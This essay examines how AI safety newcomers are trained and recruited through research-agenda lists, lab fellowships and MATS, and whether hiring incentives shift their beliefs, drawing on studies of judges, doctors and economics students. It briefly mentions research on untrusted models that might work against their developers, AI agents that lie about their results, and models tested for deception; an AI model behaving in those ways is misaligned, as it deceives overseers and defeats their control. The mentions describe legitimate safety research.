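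None of these organizations is completely independent of the labs. The UK fund's backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Anthropic contributed computing resources and that Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member, sat on the advisory board. The amount of theory in the agenda suggests that these ties did not determine its topics, but they could have made it less likely to include some questions, such as how to persuade the backers to stop developing frontier AI.

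*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* shows how a list could label its assumptions. It has a table of each research agenda's funders, a rough count of the people working on it, and how hard it assumes the alignment problem is. Work on emergent misalignment, where training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in general, is labeled "Pessimistic". A one-word label can't replace an argument, but newcomers can see from it that there is an assumption to ask about.

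### Newer lists and signs of use

Labs continued to publish lists in 2026, usually as part of an offer of money or training. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced a safety fellowship with seven priority areas, including robustness, ethics, privacy-preserving safety methods and the oversight of AI agents. Anthropic's list has no entry for ethics or privacy, so one lab's list is a poor guide to what another will support. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* reports that OpenAI wants work that is technical and grounded in experiments, a preference Anthropic shares.

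Google DeepMind and several partners offered up to $10 million for research on multi-agent safety, according to The Context's *DeepMind Bets on Multi-Agent Safety* (2026). The concern is that many AI agents could cause harm together even if each is well aligned. Anthropic had described the same problem about a year and a half earlier, in the last entry of its 2025 list, under "Miscellaneous". That list may have influenced the funding call, or both labs may simply have noticed that companies were starting to use large numbers of agents.

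Two lists from outside the labs also came out in 2026. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) covered a subject that Anthropic's technical list left out. Participants in Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as people from Shanghai AI Lab and several governments' AI institutes.

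It is harder to find out whether newcomers choose their projects from lists. UK AISI directs people seeking project ideas for its fund to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, so the labs' suggestions also reach applicants for public money. It awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in the first round, but those figures don't show where the ideas came from.

Matching projects to list entries doesn't show whether the lists influenced what fellows worked on either. Anthropic's list includes the problem of blocking new jailbreaks quickly after someone discovers them, and an Anthropic fellow developed a method for doing so that the company later used. But the fellow may have started before the list came out, or his mentors may have had the idea first and contributed it to both the list and the project. A better test would be to ask new fellows which lists they had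 read and what they would have worked on otherwise, then compare their answers with those of people who applied before a list existed.

### What newcomers gain from a list

Without a list, a new researcher who has no mentor often spends months reading, then picks a project that turns out to be impossible or already finished. A fellow who spent the first four weeks of a twelve-week program searching for a question would lose a third of her time. Experienced researchers can spare her this because they know which problems good researchers have tried and failed to solve, and which might be solvable in a few months. Much of that knowledge comes from failed attempts, which rarely become papers.

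Lab researchers are also well placed to tell a newcomer whether their company could adopt her method, which should matter to her if she wants to make its next model safer. They aren't necessarily trying to keep the best problems for themselves. Google DeepMind's safety team says it often has project ideas that people could pursue just as well outside a frontier lab, and it encourages its members to advise outside researchers.

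These are good reasons to trust a lab's list on what is feasible and what the lab would find useful, but weaker reasons to trust it on which problems matter most, because that depends on the premises.

Outsiders can also contribute only so much by answering questions that labs already have. OpenAI argues that labs are best placed to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, and that independent research is valuable partly because it can uncover new directions. A newcomer who works only on a lab's listed problems will not find many new directions.

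Outside researchers have sometimes changed the research questions labs ask. In an interview summarized by Robert Wiblin, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind counted Redwood Research's work on AI control among the most useful research from outside the companies. He mentioned its distinction between trusted models, which are too weak to be dangerous, and untrusted models, which might work against their developers. Anthropic's 2025 list cites Redwood's research, uses the same distinction and has a separate heading for AI control.

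## Lab fellowships, residencies and the prospect of a job

Frontier labs hire many of the newcomers they train. Fellows who want to be hired have a reason to care what the lab thinks of their work, and perhaps of their opinions, even if their mentors never mention jobs.

### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic opened its fellowship in late 2024 as a pilot with 10 to 15 places, mainly for mid-career technical professionals. Its researchers had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators over the previous year, and Anthropic said that supporting such collaborators had sped up progress on its own safety priorities. By autumn 2026, more than 200 fellows had taken part.

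The program's length has changed since the six-month pilot. In a 2025 advertisement for someone to lead the program, Anthropic described a version in which fellows had about two months to earn a possible four-month extension, based on their progress and performance. Fellows now get four months from the start.

The program has also spread beyond safety, as Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* reports. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, USC Viterbi (2026), the University of Southern California's engineering school, lists five tracks:

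- AI safety
- AI security
- machine learning systems and performance
- reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well
- the Anthropic Institute, which covers economics and policy

Work on machine learning systems or reinforcement learning can make models safer, but it can also make them cheaper to run or more capable. Anthropic asks applicants which tracks they prefer but considers them for every track by default, according to a copy of an earlier 2026 posting on The Rundown AI's job board. Someone who applies because she is worried about AI could therefore get an offer to work on training it. Her answer may depend on whether she accepts premise 5, that labs will build these systems anyway and that helping them from inside is worthwhile.

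Anthropic has reported the hiring of its fellows in two different ways. When it announced the May and July 2026 cohorts, it said that over 40% of the first cohort had joined the company full time. In its job posting for the same cohorts, it said that over 40% of earlier fellows had received a full-time offer. These statements would both be true if, for example, 24 of 50 fellows got offers and 21 accepted, because 48% would have received an offer and 42% would have joined. The wording leaves the offer rate uncertain, and a fellow would need that rate to judge her own chances.

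More recently, Anthropic has said that over 35% of past fellows joined it to work on safety. If that covers all 200 fellows, Anthropic has hired at least 70. The percentage is slightly lower than the first cohort's 40%, but the number of people is several times higher, since 40% of a 15-person pilot would be only six.

In its 2025 advertisement, Anthropic said that the fellowship and similar programs had recently supplied a majority of the Alignment Science team's new hires and of its papers. Evan Hubinger said in August 2025 that the fellowship and MATS were probably Anthropic's main recruiting pipelines for safety roles. So someone who wants to do safety research at Anthropic has good reason to become a fellow first, as many of her colleagues there would have done.

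Anthropic doesn't guarantee its fellows a job offer, but in its posting it asks for applicants who would be interested in a full-time role there, so people who refuse to work at a lab are likely not to apply. Agreement with premise 5 among its fellows is therefore partly a selection effect.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first Safety Fellowship runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows have OpenAI mentors and can work at Constellation in Berkeley or remotely. They get a stipend, computing support and credits for OpenAI's public interfaces, but no access to its internal systems. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) describes the program as a way to broaden the company's role in safety work amid growing scrutiny.

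OpenAI announced the fellowship a few hours after the New Yorker reported on the end of the superalignment team. According to The Next Web, the magazine also reported that OpenAI had dissolved a second safety team and stopped listing safety among its most significant activities in its tax filings. If the report is right, a fellow who wants to stay may have fewer dedicated safety teams to join.

The company's older and better-paid program, the OpenAI Residency, is for AI research in general. Residents are full employees for six months and often come from neighboring fields such as physics or neuroscience. *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (Lazarus, 2025) reports that OpenAI takes about 30 residents a year and makes an offer to nearly all who perform well. Everyone who had received an offer by July 2025 had accepted it. OpenAI didn't say how many perform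 well, so a resident's chance of getting a job can't be calculated from this. The 2026 salary was $18,300 a month, and the stated goal was to build a "talent discovery engine" (Opportunity Desk, 2025).

OpenAI has recruited through mentorship programs for years. When it was much smaller, it said these programs had produced more than 20 full-time hires in three years, or one in six of its technical staff.

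Google DeepMind mostly reaches new safety researchers through programs that other organizations run. Its researchers lead a MATS stream in London, with projects on topics such as why AI agents lie about their results. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a funding call that pays outside researchers without making them fellows. The company also supports eight-week placements in AI and engineering for undergraduates from disadvantaged and underrepresented backgrounds, according to APRIL AI Hub's *Google DeepMind Research Ready Internship Scheme 2026* (2026), but these are not specifically about safety.

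### Where MATS alumni go

MATS says about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security, and about 10% have co-founded AI safety startups. It had trained 446 fellows at the time, so 10% would be roughly 45 founders. According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, more than 80% of the first Astra cohort work full time in safety, at labs, nonprofits and government institutes.

Few of the remaining MATS alumni seem to build more capable AI. In an earlier MATS analysis, 49% of alumni were working or interning on alignment or control, 29% were doing alignment research independently and 1.4% were working or interning on capabilities. The ratio of the first group to the last was 35 to 1. A member of MATS has since put the ratio of safety jobs to capabilities jobs at 8 to 1. The two ratios may be based on different definitions, so the drop doesn't prove that more alumni are moving into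 capabilities.

In the third quarter of 2025, 123 MATS alumni answered a survey that asked how the program had helped them. MATS does not report a response rate, but it would be about 28% if the survey went to all of the roughly 446 alumni it could have reached. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer.

| What alumni credited | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
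| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Something else | 6 |

The analysis of the survey concludes that connections and credentials mattered more than skill. Skill was actually the most common single answer, but the conclusion makes some sense if you combine categories. Résumé, connections and references together account for 75 of the 126 answers, compared with 32 for skill. (Some alumni must have given more than one answer, since there are more answers than respondents.)

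These are alumni's own guesses about what helped, and a survey like this can't show whether MATS changed anyone's beliefs. It does suggest that many alumni think their careers depended on who knew them and what others could say about them, as well as on what they learned.

### What employers say they want

In early 2024, MATS interviewed 31 people in AI safety, including senior researchers, leaders and funders. It sorted researchers into three types. Iterators run many experiments quickly and adjust as results come in. Connectors develop new ways of thinking about the problem and link them to experiments. Amplifiers manage people and projects and communicate well.

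Safety teams at the labs wanted experienced Iterators most, because the teams had a backlog of experiments. Small nonprofits wanted them too, since most had formed around one founder's idea and needed people to pursue it. Funders of independent researchers preferred proposals in a few existing directions to many speculative new agendas. Few organizations were looking for Connectors, although most would make an exception for someone with a strong record. MATS concluded that it should lean toward Iterators when choosing fellows.

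The pressure to work on established agendas therefore comes from most of the job market, and a fellow would feel much of it even if she never applied to a lab. But the interviews may understate the field's need for new ideas. One reader said that asking existing organizations how many Connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants.

At the end of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Technical teams still preferred Iterators, but a majority expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the routine experiments. Interviewees also said they had too few senior researchers to supervise beginners, so they had to avoid hiring the wrong person. Having worked directly with someone they trusted counted most in an applicant's favor, more than publications, credentials or interviews.

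Labs give many of the jobs putting safety techniques into products to engineers they already employ. Applicants from fellowships have a better chance at research jobs, especially if they have specific expertise or strong "mission alignment".

MATS describes the 2025 findings as impressions from conversations, and it spoke to fewer people about governance than about technical work. Still, they explain why a mentor has so much influence over a fellow's career. If employers trust a good word from a known researcher more than a paper, a fellow has to impress that researcher. Some employers wanted mentors to fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow's qualities, such as research taste and independence. This would give employers better information and make the mentor's opinion matter even more.

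### Could the prospect of a job change what people believe?

The argument that it could has four parts:

1. Labs offer a large share of the jobs that trainees want.
2. Trainees know what the labs value.
3. Trainees who fit in are more likely to get an offer.
4. People who work as if a premise were true come to believe it.

Together these would explain how fellows could adopt the labs' assumptions without being taught them. Each is plausible, but the evidence is much stronger for the first two than for the others.

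Labs are major employers, and Anthropic alone has hired dozens of its fellows. In summer 2026 Anthropic's weekly fellowship stipend was about three times what MATS paid, although MATS also covered housing and meals. Nonprofits often can't grow quickly because they lack supervisors.

But most of Anthropic's fellows don't join Anthropic, and some alumni create their own jobs. Marius Hobbhahn had a mentor from Anthropic at MATS in the winter of 2022–23 and later founded Apollo Research. He told MATS that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without the program. According to its announcement, MATS added a track in autumn 2026 for founders and people who want to build up the field. This should give more fellows an alternative to a lab job.

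Fellows can start their own organizations instead of joining a lab, but founders may still accept the labs' premises. Apollo tests frontier models for deceptive behavior, which makes most sense if experiments on current models are informative about later ones (premise 2). Founders may also want labs as clients or partners. Where founders work is a poor guide to what they believe, so someone would have to ask them about their beliefs to find out whether alternatives to lab jobs protect people's independent thinking.

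Labs publish some of what they value, so trainees can easily find it. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) say that Google DeepMind's safety team wants people who accept that artificial general intelligence might come soon, that it could threaten humanity's existence, and that they have a responsibility to do something about it. They describe how their team's approach differs from those of other labs, mainly to attract candidates who are broadly enthusiastic about that approach. They also say that applicants without a relevant job history should explain why they want to move into the field.

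That is close to premise 1, though "might come soon" is weaker than "will". But the same notice is evidence against there being one set of opinions for trainees to copy. Farquhar and Shah expect that much of the work on current AI systems won't generalize to the ones that pose significant risks, so their team relies more on conceptual arguments about future systems. This seriously qualifies premise 2, and it comes from inside a frontier lab. They think that other labs' safety teams have a different outlook, and they admit that their own has probably made them late to some useful work on present models. A fellow would therefore have trouble finding a position on premise 2 that pleased both Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

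It is less certain that fitting in helps, but the interviews give some reason to think it does. In 2024, several growing organizations looking for managers preferred people with good social skills and some knowledge of AI safety to people with strong opinions on strategy, who might not cooperate as readily. In 2025, labs cared about mission alignment. An employer who relies on a mentor's recommendation may also be influenced by how well the mentor and fellow got on.

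However, an employer can want people who share its goal but argue about how to reach it. Farquhar and Shah report significant disagreement on their team about the best plan, and say that anyone can object to a project and get a hearing. The employers MATS interviewed wanted researchers who could work independently and choose good problems. They also recommended that training programs teach the assumptions behind different research agendas. A fellow who spots a weak assumption in her mentor's project and designs an experiment to test it might do better than one who accepts it.

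Researchers could test this part of the argument by asking people who hire for labs to rate the same work sample with one of two cover letters. One letter would express agreement with premise 2, and the other would give a thoughtful reason to doubt it. If the applicant who doubted the premise were rated lower on average, that would show that fitting in helps. Without a test like this, it is hard to separate a preference for agreement from a preference for people who have already done the relevant kind of work.

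The last part is the claim that behavior changes belief, which psychologists have studied for decades. In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) had students spend an hour on very boring tasks, then paid some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were fun. Those paid $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did. Festinger and Carlsmith argued that $20 was a good enough reason to say something false, while the students paid $1 felt an uncomfortable conflict and reduced it by changing their minds.

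If that explanation is right, it suggests an objection to the incentive argument. A fellow who works on scalable oversight because she wants a well-paid job knows why she is doing it, so she has little need to convince herself that AI systems will do much of the alignment research (premise 4). An obvious incentive might therefore change beliefs less than a subtle one. A fellow who thinks she chose the project freely would be more likely to come to believe the premise.

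*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) complicates this. In an experiment with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories, people who wrote an essay against their own view moved toward what they had written, compared with people who wrote about something neutral. But stressing that they were free to refuse made no significant difference. So acting as if you hold a view may change your opinion a little even when you know why you are doing it. We can't tell from one short essay what four months of research would do, and a fellow's research might also change her mind by giving her good evidence.

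If the first three parts are true and the last is false, the research would still change. Fellows would choose projects that rest on lab premises, publish on them and become known for them, while privately doubting the premises.

### How money can shift a field without changing anyone's mind

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) uses a model of industry-funded science to show that a field can move toward a company's preferred approach even if no researcher changes their work to please anyone.

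In their model, scientists use different methods, some of which tend to produce results that favor a company's product. The company funds scientists who already use those methods, which lets them do more research. Because the community rewards productive scientists, the funded scientists also gain more influence over which methods newcomers learn. After enough turnover, most of the field uses methods that suit the company, even though no scientist has been bribed, acted dishonestly or changed methods.

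Holman and Bruner also discussed the real case of drugs for irregular heartbeats. Patients who had many extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, so some researchers judged drugs by how well they suppressed the extra beats. Several drugs did well, but a large trial later found that patients given either of two of these drugs died more often than patients given a placebo. Researchers who trusted the measure may have been sincere, but companies still had a reason to fund them over colleagues who insisted on counting deaths.

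Suppose, in a simplified version for AI safety, that 10 researchers run experiments on current models, 10 work on theory, and the two approaches are equally good. Each experimenter trains two newcomers per generation because labs pay for extra places, while each theorist trains one. Newcomers keep the approach they learned, and the older generation retires.

| Generation | Experimenters | Theorists | Ratio |
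|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 1 to 1 |
| First | 20 | 10 | 2 to 1 |
| Second | 40 | 10 | 4 to 1 |
| Third | 80 | 10 | 8 to 1 |

After three generations, a newcomer would meet eight experimenters for every theorist. Nobody in this example has compared the two approaches, but she might reasonably infer that most experts had done so and preferred experiments. This would undermine reasoned deference, because the number of people who hold a view would be weak evidence that it is right.

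The 8-to-1 result depends on the training places growing with each group. If labs funded 20 places in experiments every generation and other funders paid for 10 in theory, the ratio would reach 2 to 1 and stay there. The result also depends on people staying where they trained. If 10% of the newcomers who train in experiments switched to theory each generation, and nobody switched the other way, there would be about 58 experimenters and 22 theorists after three generations, or 2.6 to 1. Because a little movement between approaches removes most of the imbalance, it matters whether fellows can easily change mentors or fields.

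Parts of the real training system work like the model. Alex Cloud went from fellow to co-mentor and Anthropic employee, so someone trained in one approach now helps to train other researchers. Anthropic's fellowship has taken on more than 200 people in under two years, which no agent foundations program seems to have matched.

Labs differ in an important way from the drug company in the model, which wants results that favor its product. Lab safety teams often pay people to find faults in theirs. The model also doesn't show that the approach that grows faster is worse. If experiments on current models are the best way to make later ones safe, extra places for experimenters are good for the field, but the field would look much the same if those experiments weren't the best way.

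Holman and Bruner warned that independent funding could make things worse. A funder that rewards past productivity will favor the scientists whom industry money made productive. The funder would have to correct for that, for instance by reserving money for neglected methods. UK AISI, which decided to fund areas it thought the field underrated, is closer to this than a grant program that just backs the researchers with the most papers.

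### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter on the pace of AI development. That so many employees publicly challenged their industry's direction is hard to reconcile with the idea that working at a lab makes people agree with the lab or stop thinking critically about frontier AI.

The letter is weaker evidence about the five lab premises. Someone can want AI development to slow down because she thinks very capable AI will come soon (premise 1). She can also think that experiments on present models are informative, that the best safety work happens near frontier models, and that AI will do much of the alignment research. A slowdown would give her more time for that research.

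The letter bears most directly on premise 5. Employees who call for a different pace presumably think it can change, so they don't treat their companies' plans as inevitable. But they still work there, which suggests that many of them accept the other half of the premise, that helping from inside is worthwhile. Some may see the letter as an example of that help.

It is also hard to know how common such views are. The signers came from AI companies in general, and many may never have worked on safety or taken part in a fellowship. Some employees who agreed may have been afraid to sign, and others may have signed because their colleagues did. To learn whether fellowships make people more accepting of lab plans, a researcher could compare former fellows with other safety staff the same company hired in the same year. If the fellows were much less likely to sign, that would fit the incentive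 argument, although they might have been less critical before they applied.

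## Whether training changes beliefs

To tell whether a fellowship changed anyone's mind, a researcher would need to know what the fellows would have believed if they hadn't attended. Comparing former fellows with their colleagues, as one could with the open letter, wouldn't show this. AI safety programs have published almost nothing that would help, so the best evidence comes from studies of judges, doctors and economics students.

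### An audit of 17 programs

In 2026 an evaluation specialist new to AI safety checked what 17 talent programs had published about their own results. The programs included MATS, ARENA, LASR Labs, SPAR, Astra and the Anthropic Fellows Program.

| What programs published | Programs, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Measures of success chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
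| The full cost of each successful outcome | 1 |
| A response rate for the survey behind their claims | 2 |
| Caveats next to their main figure | 2 |

Programs that discussed what would have happened without them relied on participants' own guesses. The auditor thought MATS was among the most open of the 17 programs. MATS had reported that 46% of alumni answered an earlier survey, and that 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen might well have entered the field anyway. The auditor concluded that MATS might be measuring the effect of whom it selects and reporting it as the effect of its training.

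MATS replied that its main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, even if some would have got there without it. It also argued that its fellows would presumably have gone somewhere better if they could have. In its earlier survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, and 24% said the program had sped it up by at least a month. MATS added that Coefficient Giving, one of its funders, had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but had not published the results.

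Both arguments have gaps. Someone who would attend without pay may still need the mentor, so the 30% figure doesn't show that those people would have succeeded alone. On the other side, fellows' choice of MATS shows that they preferred it to their next option, but not by how much. "Possibly" is also weak evidence of impact. MATS's claim about speed is easier to test, as the auditor pointed out, because anyone could compare how long accepted and rejected applicants took to find their first job in the field.

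One commenter suggested that MATS choose randomly among its best applicants for one round. MATS objected that volunteer mentors would not accept fellows they hadn't chosen and that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. It added that every cohort matters because only a few years are left before artificial general intelligence. This last reason is a version of premise 1, that very capable AI will come soon. Someone who expects it to take decades would find a year's delay much easier to justify.

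The audit covers only what programs had published by then. One person carried it out, using AI for the first search and checking the figures by hand. ML4Good, which runs short AI safety courses, said the audit had prompted it to publish an impact assessment, and that it would aim to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

The audit was also about careers, and a program could change its fellows' job prospects without changing their opinions, or the reverse. No AI safety program seems to have published a survey of fellows' views on questions like the five lab premises before and after they attended. MATS has asked fellows how much their skills improved, and its summer 2026 application included the risk-ranking question. MATS could get a simple before-and-after measure by asking that question again on the last day, but it would only measure how closely fellows agree with MATS about risk.

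### Comparing people on either side of a cut-off

The auditor proposed a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants who just got in with applicants who just missed. Suppose a program admits everyone who scores at least 70 out of 100. People who scored 71 are probably very similar to people who scored 69, but only the first group attended. If the two groups differ sharply afterward, the program is the likely reason.

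To adapt this to beliefs, suppose the percentage of people who agree with premise 2 after the program follows this formula:

agreement = 66 + 0.5 × (score − 70) + 8 × admitted

Here "admitted" is 1 for fellows and 0 for everyone else. The 0.5 means that agreement rises by half a percentage point for each point of application score, even among people who never attend. If fellows scored 80 on average and rejected applicants scored 50, then 79% of fellows would agree (66 + 5 + 8), compared with 56% of rejected applicants (66 − 10). Selection accounts for 15 points of that 23-point gap, and training accounts for 8. A researcher who plots agreement against score would see an 8-point jump at a score of 70.

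The method assumes that small differences in score are mostly luck. The auditor cited a senior researcher who rated 60 junior AI safety researchers and later rated them again. The average barely changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The senior researcher had at first rated one of the two strongest performers below average. With ratings this noisy, the last person admitted may be no more promising than the first person rejected.

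MATS would be harder to study this way because it has no single cut-off for admission. In summer 2026, the empirical track used a score to choose which applicants reached the mentors, but most of those applicants didn't get an offer. If passing the score cut-off raised an applicant's chance of a place by only 5 percentage points, an 8-point effect on beliefs would appear as a jump of 0.4 points, too small for any survey to detect.

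A better comparison group would be the applicants whom mentors wanted but couldn't take. Streams ranked 189 people that summer and 126 got offers, which leaves 63 in this group. Comparing them with fellows wouldn't be a true regression discontinuity, because mentors may have ranked stronger applicants higher, but it would still be much better than comparing fellows with everyone who applied.

### A survey of beliefs

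A good survey would ask for probabilities, such as how likely it is that AI systems will do most alignment research by 2032, because fellows can work on premises they doubt. It should also ask why respondents hold each premise and what would change their minds. Readers who don't know which respondents attended a fellowship could then separate conclusions that people have tested from views they have reasons to defer to and assumptions they haven't examined.

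The survey also needs a question that people answer by making a choice. Conversable Economist's *Maybe studying economics does not make you selfish* (2024) points out that an economics class might make students more willing to admit selfish motives without changing how they behave. Similarly, a fellowship might teach people what to say about scalable oversight without changing what they believe. Researchers could ask everyone to divide a real $10,000 grant among several projects, some of which are worthwhile only if a particular premise is true.

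The first survey should go out after applications close but before anyone hears the result. An outside researcher should run it and promise that nobody choosing fellows will see the answers, because applicants would otherwise have a reason to write what they think mentors want. Fellows and rejected applicants should take the survey again on the same dates, in the program's last week and a year later, since a surprising new model could change both groups' minds.

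Even with a perfect survey, one cohort would be too small. With the 108 fellows who accepted offers that summer, 63 near misses and about 75% agreement overall, the smallest difference that a study would have an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

2.8 × √[0.75 × 0.25 × (1/108 + 1/63)] ≈ 0.19,

or 19 percentage points. If only 46% of each group replied, it would be about 28 points. To detect a 10-point effect, researchers would have to combine about four cohorts if everyone replied, or about eight at the lower rate. The first survey would reduce these numbers somewhat, because researchers could compare each person's answers with their own earlier ones. The auditor recommended pooling data across programs for the same reason.

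Other problems would remain however many people took part:

- **Missing replies.** Rejected applicants who have lost interest in AI safety may ignore the survey. Those who reply would then look more like fellows than the whole group does. One commenter on the audit suggested paying them $50 each.
- **Other training.** A near miss at MATS may get into another fellowship and meet the same premises there. The comparison would then make MATS's effect look smaller than it is.
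- **Unusual fellows.** People near the cut-off tell us little about the strongest fellows, who may be harder to persuade or may get more of their mentor's attention.
- **Consent.** Applicants gave their scores and details so that a program could assess them. A program that wants to use them for research would need permission or another legal basis.

A study like this would also measure the effect of the whole fellowship, when the more interesting question is whether lab mentors have a different effect from other mentors. Answering that would require comparing similar fellows in different streams. Researchers could do this well by choosing between equally good matches with a coin toss, as in the example of Maya and Leo, but few fellows in any cohort would be so evenly matched.

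### Judges who studied economics

From 1976 to 1998, the Economics Institute for Federal Judges taught American judges economics in an intensive course, initially three weeks long and later two. Its founder, Henry Manne, was a leading figure in law and economics, a movement whose members judge laws largely by their costs and benefits. Businesses and conservative foundations paid for much of the program. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended.

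For about a decade the course had more applicants than places and admitted them in the order they applied, so chance partly determined when a judge attended. Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, used this to separate the effect of training from that of selection. They compared how each judge's decisions changed after the course with changes among colleagues on the same court who attended in other years. They left judges who never attended out of the main analysis because those judges had differed from attendees from the start.

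In the years just after the course, judges used more economics language in their opinions, an increase of about 0.36 standard deviations in a sample of 5,267 opinions. They also became 16 percentage points more likely to vote against federal labor and environmental agencies, based on 2,639 votes, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 29 points. In 70,784 criminal cases, judges became 6 percentage points more likely to impose a prison sentence, although the course did not focus on criminal law.

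The training may not have caused the result on agencies, because in three of the four main analyses, judges' votes had started moving in that direction before they attended. Some may have signed up because they were becoming more skeptical of regulation. The early movement disappears in several other checks, but Ash and colleagues say they can't fully rule out this explanation.

The 2024 version of *Ideas Have Consequences* is also more cautious about some results than the 2022 version. The 2022 abstract reported that the course made judges favor weaker antitrust enforcement. The 2024 abstract omits this claim, and the paper describes the antitrust estimates as mostly noisy and null.

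The effect on judges' language seems to have been largest when the ideas were new. It was about half a standard deviation before 1987, but close to zero over the whole period and all later years. It also wasn't significant when Ash and colleagues included judges who never attended, perhaps because those judges were learning economics elsewhere. Applicants who don't get a fellowship could similarly pick up the labs' assumptions from podcasts, papers and friends.

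The organizers invited both liberal and conservative economists. But according to one regular instructor, the liberals had to teach subjects far from their own, while the conservatives taught more forcefully. A course, like a list of research problems, can lean one way because of what it covers, even if every lesson is sound.

Some judges learned a method from people whose politics they disliked. Robert Carter, a district judge who called himself a social progressive, thought the economists had "Neanderthal views" on race and social policy, but he said the course taught him to weigh the cost of a social good against the gain. A fellow could likewise distrust AI companies and still adopt her lab mentor's way of choosing problems.

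These changes don't show that the course misled anyone. Ash and colleagues cite research finding that judges with this kind of training were less likely to have their antitrust decisions appealed. They also say that whether the changes were good depends on one's view of the economics.

### Doctors and the places that trained them

New doctors in the United States complete a residency, several years of supervised practice. A national system assigns most of them to programs by matching the preferences of doctors and programs, much as MATS matches applicants and streams. Where they train therefore depends partly on chance and partly on their own choices.

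Chen and colleagues (2014), writing in the medical journal JAMA, asked whether doctors who trained in regions with high medical spending later spent more on care. They studied 2,851 primary care doctors and 491,948 patients on Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older people, according to the AMA's *Residency location affects physicians' spending patterns*. The doctors had finished their residencies between 1992 and 2010, George Washington University reports.

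Among doctors in their first seven years of practice, those who trained in the highest-spending regions spent 29% more per patient than those who trained in the lowest, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors. After 16 years of practice, there was no difference. The influence of training may wear off, but the more experienced doctors also trained earlier, so the difference may be between generations.

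The effect of training also depended on where doctors later worked. AJMC's *Residency Has Lasting Effect on Spending Habits of Doctors* (2014) reports a spending difference by training of $1,926 per patient per year among doctors who practiced in high-spending regions. It also says that doctors keep their expensive habits when they move to lower-spending regions. That seems too strong, since The Hospitalist reports no difference by training among doctors in low-spending regions.

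The study's main weakness is that it doesn't establish cause. A medical student who likes ordering tests may prefer a hospital where everyone orders them. To rule this out, researchers would need to know how doctors would have practiced before residency, which is hard to measure because they hadn't started practicing.

The effect of a first job is easier to study, because researchers can assess doctors as they leave residency and again later. Weng, Van Parys and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Regional Practice Environment Intensity and the Ability of Internists*, followed 2,714 doctors who moved to a new region after residency. Ten years later, those who had moved to places with heavier use of medical services had become worse at recognizing when a patient needed less care. Doctors choose where to move, so this doesn't prove cause either, but it suggests that people keep absorbing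 local habits after their training ends.

### Medical schools that limited gifts

Drug companies used to give American medical students gifts or invite them to events about once a week on average. Some medical schools began to restrict this, often because of state laws or military rules. Students in consecutive years could therefore have different amounts of contact with drug companies for reasons that had little to do with the students themselves.

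King, Essick and colleagues (2013), in *Medical school gift restriction policies and physician prescribing of newly marketed psychotropic medications*, studied 14 schools that had restricted gifts by 2004. They looked at prescriptions from 2008 and 2009 for three new drugs, none of which was a major advance on older ones. They compared doctors who graduated in 2003 or 2004, after the policy, with earlier graduates of the same schools. To allow for changes over time, they made the same comparison at 20 schools that didn't restrict gifts until 2008.

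For the new stimulant, the calculation before any adjustments looks like this:

| Share of stimulant prescriptions for the new drug | Earlier graduates | Later graduates | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools that restricted gifts by 2004 | 7.4% | 5.9% | −1.5 points |
| Comparison schools | 8.3% | 9.1% | +0.8 points |

The difference between the two changes is −2.3 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any fixed difference between the schools and any trend that affected all of them equally.

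King and colleagues estimated that the policy cut the odds of prescribing the new stimulant by 56% among 2,449 prescribers, after adjusting for factors such as specialty and how patients paid. The raw percentages in the table imply a cut of only about 29%, so the size of this effect depends heavily on the adjustments. The estimated cut for a new antipsychotic was 75%, but only 102 of 1,172 doctors had prescribed it. For a new antidepressant, with almost 5,000 prescribers, the estimated effect was an increase in prescribing, but it was not significant.

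The biggest uncertainty is whether the effect came from the limits on gifts or from lessons about drug marketing, which schools may have introduced at the same time. King and colleagues couldn't separate the two. For two of the three drugs, the estimated effect was stronger at schools where students had been under the policy for at least half of their education.

### Economics students

People often say that studying economics makes students selfish, partly because many economic models assume that everyone pursues their own interests. Economics students do seem more selfish in some earlier studies, but as the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2023) points out, most of those studies accounted poorly for who chooses to study economics.

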